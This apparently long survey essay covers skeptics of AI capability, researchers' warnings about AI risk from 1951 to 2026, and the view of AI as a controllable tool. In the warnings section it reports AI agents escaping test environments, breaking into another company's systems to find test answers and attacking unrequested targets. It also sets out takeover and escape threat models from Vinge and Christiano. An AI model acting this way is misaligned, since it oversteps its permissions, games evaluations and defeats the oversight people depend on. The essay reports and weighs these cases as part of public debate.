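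The theorem's defenders could answer that people can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper, so some human behaviour is as hard to predict as a code. Guerzhoy considers this and points out that such behaviour may be much easier to learn if the data include the pen-and-paper steps. He does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, but his objection looks decisive against the proof as it stands, because van Rooij and her colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is among the unlearnable patterns.

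Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that AI systems would in practice fail to match human behaviour even approximately and would be at best "decoys". According to Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij repeated this in 2026, saying that companies will not even get close however much they spend. Although no finite set of results can refute a theorem about rates of growth, language models predict people's next words far better than chance, over long passages, and they keep improving. Human-level ability also differs from human-like behaviour, since a machine can prove a theorem without behaving like anyone in particular.

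### LeCun on the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). A world model predicts the result of a possible action from the present state of things. A robot with one could try out several actions in the model before moving.

In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun granted that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but said that most of the physical world is not like that, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere a person can, or a robot that does a new job without training. At the end of November he went further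 and said that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum takes a related view in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), citing young children as evidence that there is far more to intelligence than language.

LeCun has often backed his view with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, the child has taken in some 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The comparison ignores how much can be learned from each byte. Much of what the eye receives repeats what it received a moment before, and people blind from birth grow up as intelligent as anyone else. The leading models also now learn from images and from trial and error as well as from text,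 so the limits of learning from text alone may not apply to them.

LeCun's earlier predictions have a mixed record. In 2022 he said that no text-trained model, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. In 2023 he argued that errors must accumulate as a model writes. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irreversibly off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, that probability is 37 percent for a thousand tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for ten thousand. This argument is hard to reconcile with the millions of lines of checked proof that models have written. The formula assumes that nothing catches a mistake, but a model can review its work, and the proof checker Lean rejects any step that does not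 follow. LeCun has been right so far about robots and cars, although driverless taxis carry passengers in parts of some cities.

LeCun still expects human-level AI, but by a route other than language models. His low opinion of those models does not explain why he is unafraid of human-level AI. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments came from bad design and were "totally preventable". That is a judgement about engineering, which someone who shared his view of language models could easily reject.

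### Marcus on reliability

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, has argued for years that neural networks are good at patterns but unreliable at reasoning, and that they should be combined with explicit symbolic rules. In Dubai in December 2026, he said that present systems lack reliability and deep understanding and that AGI will not arrive in 2027, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*.

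Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but it did not change his mind. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work for months. If AGI had arrived, Marcus writes, nobody would have needed him. Roitblat (2025) makes the same complaint about AI in general, arguing that models succeed because people have already done most of the work of setting up the problem. The complaint is reasonable, but the amount of human help that models need can shrink, and the need for a guide on one of the hardest problems in mathematics is little evidence of a similar need in easier work.

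Marcus also doubts that success in mathematics will carry over to other fields. After OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October, he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) that the system might be a real step toward AGI or might only exploit a field in which software can check every answer. OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell. The proof checker Lean is a symbolic system, so the results give some support to his old case for combining neural networks with symbolic systems. They count somewhat against the view that such a combination would need a fundamentally different kind of network.

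In 2022 he listed five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029. They included cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI now seems close to converting proofs this way, but his prediction about cooking seems likely to hold for now. On code, Landgrebe and Smith call language models very effective for software but add that someone must review the output carefully.

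*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an AI system can fail at seemingly obvious tasks and still have outstanding general intelligence, because its strengths need not match human ones. By the same reasoning, a brilliant result in one field is no evidence of ability in others. The argument weakens Marcus's inference from odd mistakes to a lack of intelligence, but unreliability is still a problem for an employer who needs the work to be right every time.

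Despite his doubts, Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, accuses the leading companies of doing something "irreversible and incredibly dangerous" without public consent. He does not worry much about extinction, but a system can do harm because it is unreliable.

### Klainerman on concepts

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman accepts that AI can prove hard theorems but denies that this is the heart of mathematics. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (October 2026), he compares two men who worked on the same problem. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained which equations can be solved this way and why, through the symmetries of their solutions, and his ideas transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI's results do not show that it could do what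 Galois did. The famous open problems suit AI well because people have already posed the questions and developed the concepts.

He is unimpressed by OpenAI's solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The solution constructs flows that break down, but they are so contrived that they reveal little about real fluids. Before computers could help, he would have thought it "professional malpractice" to encourage anyone to attempt such a construction.

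Klainerman doubts that AI will soon improve itself without people, because he expects major advances in AI that need new ideas to remain human work for the foreseeable future. Training improves a model's performance on an objective that people supply, such as predicting the next token, and he sees no such objective for inventing calculus or genetics. "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?" he asks. The texts that models learn from also leave out the thinking that came before the words.

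The evolutionary argument is a reply to this, since natural selection had no objective for calculus either. It favoured creatures that left more offspring, and some of their descendants invented calculus. A simple objective can evidently produce abilities that nobody could infer from it, though this does not show that the objectives used in AI will do so. The missing record of thought is also less of an obstacle than it was, because models trained by reinforcement learning generate long attempts of their own and learn from which ones succeed. Klainerman's deeper reason for doubt is his belief that the mind explores a mathematical reality beyond the physical world. Without that belief, his argument is only about present methods.

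Other mathematicians share his view of what their subject is for. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the geometer William Thurston's remark that mathematics produces understanding, not theorems by themselves. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, wants mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their field instead of asking what will happen to it. That is good advice whatever AI can do, so it is not evidence that AI has a limit. People may continue to choose the questions themselves even if a machine could choose well.

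Much depends on which human sets the standard. Hardly anyone with a secondary education has ever invented a mathematical concept, so a machine could outperform most adults across all mental work without refuting Klainerman. If he is right, though, it could not match the best scientists. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicts that AI will match them, and that within a few years it will be superhuman at mathematics, producing its own conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman calls the forecast irresponsible. Marcus observed that nobody had yet drawn any general lessons about mathematics from the 250,000-page Riemann proof, but he was writing two days after it came out.

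## The warnings researchers have published, 1951 to 2026

In 1951, a year after arguing that machines could think, Turing told an audience that if he was right, we should expect them to take control at some stage. For the next half century, such warnings came mostly from individuals writing about machines that nobody knew how to build, and they seldom called for any action. In 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed a warning together. Several of the people closest to the work wanted to slow it down, but by December 2026 no government had required a slowdown.

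### Individual warnings, 1951 to 2000

Turing gave his lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", to a discussion group in Manchester. Once machines began to think, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He was alluding to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which people destroy their machines for fear that the machines will replace them.

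In Turing's account, people lose control because the machines think better than they do, not because anyone misuses them. He did not ask anyone to prevent this. In a BBC talk the same year, he considered turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that people would still feel "greatly humbled" as a species. In the lecture, he also expected intellectuals to oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs. He thought they would be wrong to worry, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

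In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might be unable to stop machines from pursuing their own objectives, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than its makers would design even cleverer ones. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity" for what would follow. He wrote in the magazine *Omni* in 1983 that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that nobody could foresee history beyond that point, just as nobody can see into a black hole.

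In 1993 Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. "Shortly after, the human era will be ended," he wrote, and he counted physical extinction among the possibilities. He doubted that anyone could keep such a machine locked up. He compared it to a prisoner confined to a house who can communicate only with his jailers, who think a million times more slowly than he does. Vinge thought the prisoner would, within a few years of his own time, come up with helpful advice that would also set him free.

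Vinge feared loss of control, but he did not ask for a ban. He argued that superhuman machines would bring such great economic and military advantages that forbidding them would only ensure somebody else got them first. He preferred research on computers that make people more intelligent. His thirty-year forecast for superhuman intelligence ran out in 2023, but he also said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

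In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, compared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large installations, but someone could misuse the newer technologies with little more than knowledge. He expected "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". He feared loss of control equally, because engineered organisms, tiny machines and robots might all copy themselves. He thought computers powerful enough for a human-level robot would exist by about 2030.

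Joy proposed "relinquishment", under which scientists would give up the most dangerous lines of research, swear something like the Hippocratic oath, and accept inspections like those that enforce arms treaties. None of this happened, and the American government was then starting a national nanotechnology programme. Joy had asked for a prohibition fifteen years before the first big open letter on AI, which asked only for research, so the requests did not simply become stronger over the years. The number of people making strong requests, and who they were, changed later.

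### Open letters, 2015 to 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published that first letter in January 2015. It is a mild document whose signatories expected huge benefits from AI and recommended more research on avoiding its pitfalls, because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An accompanying research agenda covered both misuse and loss of control, with topics ranging from autonomous weapons and computer security to controlling very capable systems. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk attracted most of the attention, but Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio (another pioneer of neural networks) and even LeCun signed too.

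Builders of AI therefore took part in the public warnings from the beginning, although a researcher gives up little by asking for more research. That request has also had the clearest success. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and by July it had awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams.

The institute's next well-known letter, published on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, was much stronger. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The letter mentions propaganda and lost jobs, but its most striking question is whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

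No pause followed, and no government imposed a moratorium. Within a year, Google and Anthropic had models that rivalled or surpassed GPT-4. Musk announced his own AI company less than four months after the letter came out.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, so studying the dangers of AI on them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a good objection to pausing for research, but the signatories also wanted to use the six months to agree on shared safety rules and have independent experts check that companies followed them. That did not require better models, and Amodei now asks for something quite similar.

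Hinton did not sign the letter, but on 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* reported that he had left Google after ten years so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He feared both misuse and loss of control. He found it hard to see how to "prevent the bad actors from using it for bad things", and he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away. He didn't want companies to scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it, but they did so anyway. His departure mattered mostly because he was hard to dismiss as someone who did not understand the technology.

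At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", comparing the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It did not specify whether extinction would come from misuse or from loss of control, or what anyone should do about it, which made it easy to sign. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of the three companies furthest ahead, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Amodei. The three executives continued to develop the products they were warning the public about.

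The statement asked for AI risk to be treated as a priority, a request that is hard to refuse or to enforce. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and acknowledged that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or not. Britain set up an institute to test such models. The statement was probably one of several influences that led to these steps.

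"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" appeared in *Science* in May 2024. Its 25 authors, including Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use and "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety, and they wanted companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They also asked governments to be ready to license the most capable systems, restrict their autonomy, or halt their development if those systems showed worrying abilities.

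A day later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The promise was voluntary, and each company would set its own limits. The signs on the budget were poor. That same month, OpenAI dissolved a team working on the control of superintelligence, to which it had pledged a fifth of its computing power.

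In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that the work could be safe and controllable. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton, Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice among the first signatories. Russell denied that this was a ban in the usual sense, since it only required adequate safety measures first, but in practice nobody could begin until the consensus existed.

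The institute's main fear was loss of control, though Bengio also mentioned malicious use. Several supporters distinguished between tools and agents, a distinction also common in the wider dispute. They wanted AI tools for medicine, energy and education, but no autonomous machines smarter than people. In a poll the institute published with the call, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that 95 percent do not want a race to superintelligence. That goes further than the poll, which found only that 5 percent support the present unregulated development.

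No country has adopted the prohibition. The closest the United States came was a promise from Senator Bernie Sanders in September 2026 that he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. The Future of Life Institute was behind the letters of 2015, March 2023 and 2025, so the shift from calling for research to calling for a pause and then a prohibition partly reflects its own change of mind. But Hinton and Bengio, who signed both the first letter and the last, changed their positions too.

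### The companies' employees ask for a way to slow down

In a 19,000-word essay published in January 2026, Amodei warned that AI might seize power, that autocratic states might use it for repression, and that individuals might use it to make biological weapons, Semafor reports. He wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but he also criticised "doomerism". He called for safety research, transparency laws and controls on chip exports to China, and he wanted democracies to move quickly enough to stay ahead of autocracies. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello, but he was not yet calling for AI to slow down to their speed.

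On 28 July employees of competing companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with 1,171 signatures. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and saw a real danger that progress would then outrun people's "ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They argued that society may therefore need the option to slow development, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

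Senior figures signed as well as junior staff, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and senior figures at Google. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, signed as vice presidents of Meta and Google. AI developers had endorsed research into a distant problem in 2015, but they were now describing one that their own next models might cause.

The signatories made a modest request. They asked for the means to slow down, such as ways of verifying that a rival has slowed down too, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The statement is therefore closer to the 2015 letter than to the 2023 one, though the research it asks for would be about ways to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories,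 told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

Their comments, made in a personal capacity, are often blunter than the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration in which AI systems build better AI systems. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to begin designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. The main fear is loss of control, but Micah Carroll of OpenAI also expected the consequences of misuse to grow with every new generation of models.

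The statement came out shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to the test. The American government had already forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks under export controls, and had delayed the full release of one of OpenAI's. Nolan describes these restrictions as having few rules and little transparency. They limited who could use certain models but did not control the pace of the research that produces them.

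The United States and China later set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline may help build trust, but it provides no way to verify that anyone has slowed down.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that people who build AI seriously believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

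Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. Researchers who see the dangers carry on, in his view, because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. According to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, he thought Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory. He feared loss of control above all. His posts set out no detailed policy, but he thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

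Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Other researchers had resigned over safety before him, with far less effect. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. By September, the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations had made people more receptive to such warnings, and a story about extinction is simple and frightening. This explains the timing well, but it doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

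The reply from inside Anthropic probably did as much to spread the alarm. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), wrote the next day that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the probability at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger was concerned with loss of control, and he was describing the state of his own field, not asking for anything. Outsiders can check his claim that there is no plan more easily than they can check his percentage.

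A few days later Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher who had left Google DeepMind in July, wrote that AI might kill everyone and that "we might be running out of time" to avoid it, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026). Much of this was new only to the public. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, leading figures had been giving similar odds for years, including Amodei, who in 2025 gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly".

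On 9 September, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the board of the non-profit that oversees the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published that day, Christiano (2026) estimates a 4 percent risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within the next year and a 15 percent risk within three years. He presents these as rough subjective beliefs, not based on a model.

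Christiano argued that if AI systems take over all the work of AI research, every improvement in them supplies more and better researchers, and this feedback might produce superintelligence within months. He also argued that because companies train their agents to obtain as much reward as they can, an agent could come to undermine human control and hide what it had done if that brought more reward. He believed that recent incidents had turned this from a theoretical possibility into a practical one. If people build superintelligence without better methods of alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and most people could die.

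Christiano asked for coordination within and between countries. He also thought companies could do a lot on their own by slowing development where necessary, sharing evidence of risk and agreeing on common standards. He wanted the public to judge OpenAI and its competitors by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

In a podcast published on 16 November, an OpenAI board member said that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He had raised his estimate partly because AI had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. The increase may be smaller than the headline suggests, because someone choosing between 1 and 10 percent might round 4 percent up to 10.

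Christiano now wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said. Unsophisticated intruders had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the work on algorithms. If a company later slowed down for safety, whoever had stolen its methods could race ahead. Stopping now would therefore keep it possible to slow down when it matters most. He estimated that better security would take perhaps six to twelve months. The companies have not stopped, and Christiano, who was speaking as a private citizen, admitted that few people share his view.

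### Amodei's plan and the White House's answer

On 12 September Amodei published the first of his two essays on slowing down. He wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models. Two developments had persuaded him. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack. He thought a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months by infecting enormous numbers of computers.

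Amodei listed misuse and economic disruption among the risks of AI, but both of his reasons for slowing down concerned loss of control. He asked every leading company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the company was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. He then wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law might prevent such agreements. Finally, he wanted democratic governments to try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He believed even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

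President Donald Trump rejected the idea within days. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it there, because "whoever wins AI, wins". He conceded that there could be guardrails but blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. Vinge had made the same competitive argument against a ban in 1993. Amodei also wants to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, but he draws the opposite conclusion about how fast to develop it.

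On 29 September Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, but Amodei called the accord only "a start".

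The accord includes much of what Amodei had asked for on outside checks. It mentions possible future laws but leaves companies free to develop AI as fast as they like. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, so any American law against superintelligence will have to define the word carefully.

The public was more receptive than the president. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55 and 77 percent of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. Much of this range may come from the wording. When CBS News and YouGov asked what companies should do about the speed of research, 12 percent chose stopping, while 30 percent did when Quinnipiac University offered the option of stopping "until their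 safety can be evaluated". In three of the four polls that give results by party, most Republicans thought AI was moving too fast.

Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, turns the plan into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself entirely without people, and provide for pacing the most advanced work more generally. Federal rules would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei still regards a complete stop or pause as "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely.

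The most concrete result of the warnings so far is that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and to protect its files from theft. No incident prompted the delay, according to the passage StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting fourteen days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

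Amodei's critics thought his essay did not go far enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction, but wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have them resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

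Much of this disagreement is about how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. If Amodei is right that a year or two would help a great deal, the United States might be able to use part of its lead to work on safety, though he estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks the work needs many years, more than a lead of that size would allow, so he considers an agreement with China close to essential.

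## The view that the danger is a tool in human hands

In May 1960 *Science* published Norbert Wiener's warning about machines that learn, and in September it published a reply by Arthur Samuel of IBM. The two men disagreed about whether a machine could do something its makers never intended. Samuel thought it could not, and many people who see AI as a tool still hold a version of his view. They think the danger lies in what people do with AI, as with other powerful technologies.

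### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener disputed the belief that people can always step in and change what a machine does because nothing comes out of it that they did not put in. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement, each with a fixed weight. The learning program periodically reviewed the record of past games and calculated which weights best fitted the winning games. After ten to twenty hours, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

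Wiener worried about machines' speed as much as their ability to learn. People might eventually understand anything a machine did, but perhaps only long after it had finished. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points in a way that destroys the nation. If people cannot interrupt a machine in time, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

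Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He said any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from those by rules the programmer laid down. Two years later Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) still held this view, complaining in draft comments on one of Wiener's older papers that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". He also noted that Wiener himself, in 1952, had seen nothing worse in machines than "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

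Samuel was right that nobody needs to suppose a will to explain these disasters. The bottle factory is a badly instructed tool with no wants of its own. Its owner chose the goal, and somebody should have set a limit on output or checked the warehouse. But Samuel conceded a good deal to Wiener when he wrote of "subsidiary intentions". An owner who wants profit and a programmer who writes "maximum output" have together created a subsidiary intention that neither of them has.

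Samuel's other claim, that the machine follows rules specified by the programmer, has held up poorly. Even in checkers, he supplied the factors and the program adjusted the weights. A language model gets its parameters from training, so nobody could predict from its engineers' code how it will answer a question. Wiener anticipated this, but he did not explain why people would put such a machine in charge of a factory without first testing it and making sure they could turn it off.

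### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the fullest recent case that people would do no such thing. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they do not mean trivial. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

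Narayanan and Kapoor's main distinction is between capability and power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Similarly, a very capable AI system is not automatically powerful. It becomes powerful when somebody gives it money, equipment, passwords or permission to act. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody could keep these things from it, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate instead on controlling its access to these resources and permissions.

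This distinction is useful, but the example of early humans also supports the other side. Our ancestors made their own tools, using mental abilities that other animals lacked, and the other animals had no say in it.

The second part of the argument is that adoption is slow. A new method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are now old, and the argument relies more on areas where mistakes do serious harm. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors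 already knew. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators make them more cautious.

Slow adoption gives institutions time to exercise control. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a human to approve every action, because that person would soon become a rubber stamp. Nor do they want to rely on the system having good aims. They favour ordinary engineering precautions that lie between the two:

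- audits before a system goes into use and at intervals afterwards
- monitoring that alerts a person when the system behaves unusually
- circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a preset limit
- "least privilege", a rule from computer security that gives each user or program only the access its task requires
- designs that make its actions reversible

They expect companies to adopt most of this out of self-interest, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. In self-driving cars, for example, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Uber sold its unit and Cruise lost its licence.

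Their answer to Wiener follows from this. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as fast as possible, and it runs red lights and steals the paperclips. The owner would switch it off and send it back, and nobody would put that model in charge of anything larger. A system has to do well at small tasks before people trust it with big ones, so the bottle factory would have failed its trial.

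Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the market failed with social media, where companies neglected safety for years, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. They also leave military AI out of the essay, saying it needs separate treatment. This is a large omission from a theory about what people do with AI, because armed forces intend to hurt people.

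They later refined the view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, which argues that most limits on an AI system's power are outside it, in laws, budgets and people's decisions, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote, they admit that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems do learn to improve themselves.

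In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal at all. He accepted that its effects on jobs would come slowly but was much more worried about attacks. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan say that attackers don't have to wait for others to adopt AI. A criminal can start using it immediately, even though a hospital may take ten years to redesign its work around it. Slow adoption therefore gives no protection against misuse, and their argument about misuse depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do.

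### The companies behind the systems

People other than criminals and terrorists can also do harm with a tool. When the Future of Life Institute called in March 2023 for a pause in training the largest models, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected that it was worrying about the wrong thing. Their 2021 paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", described language models as systems that string words together by probability, without any grasp of meaning.

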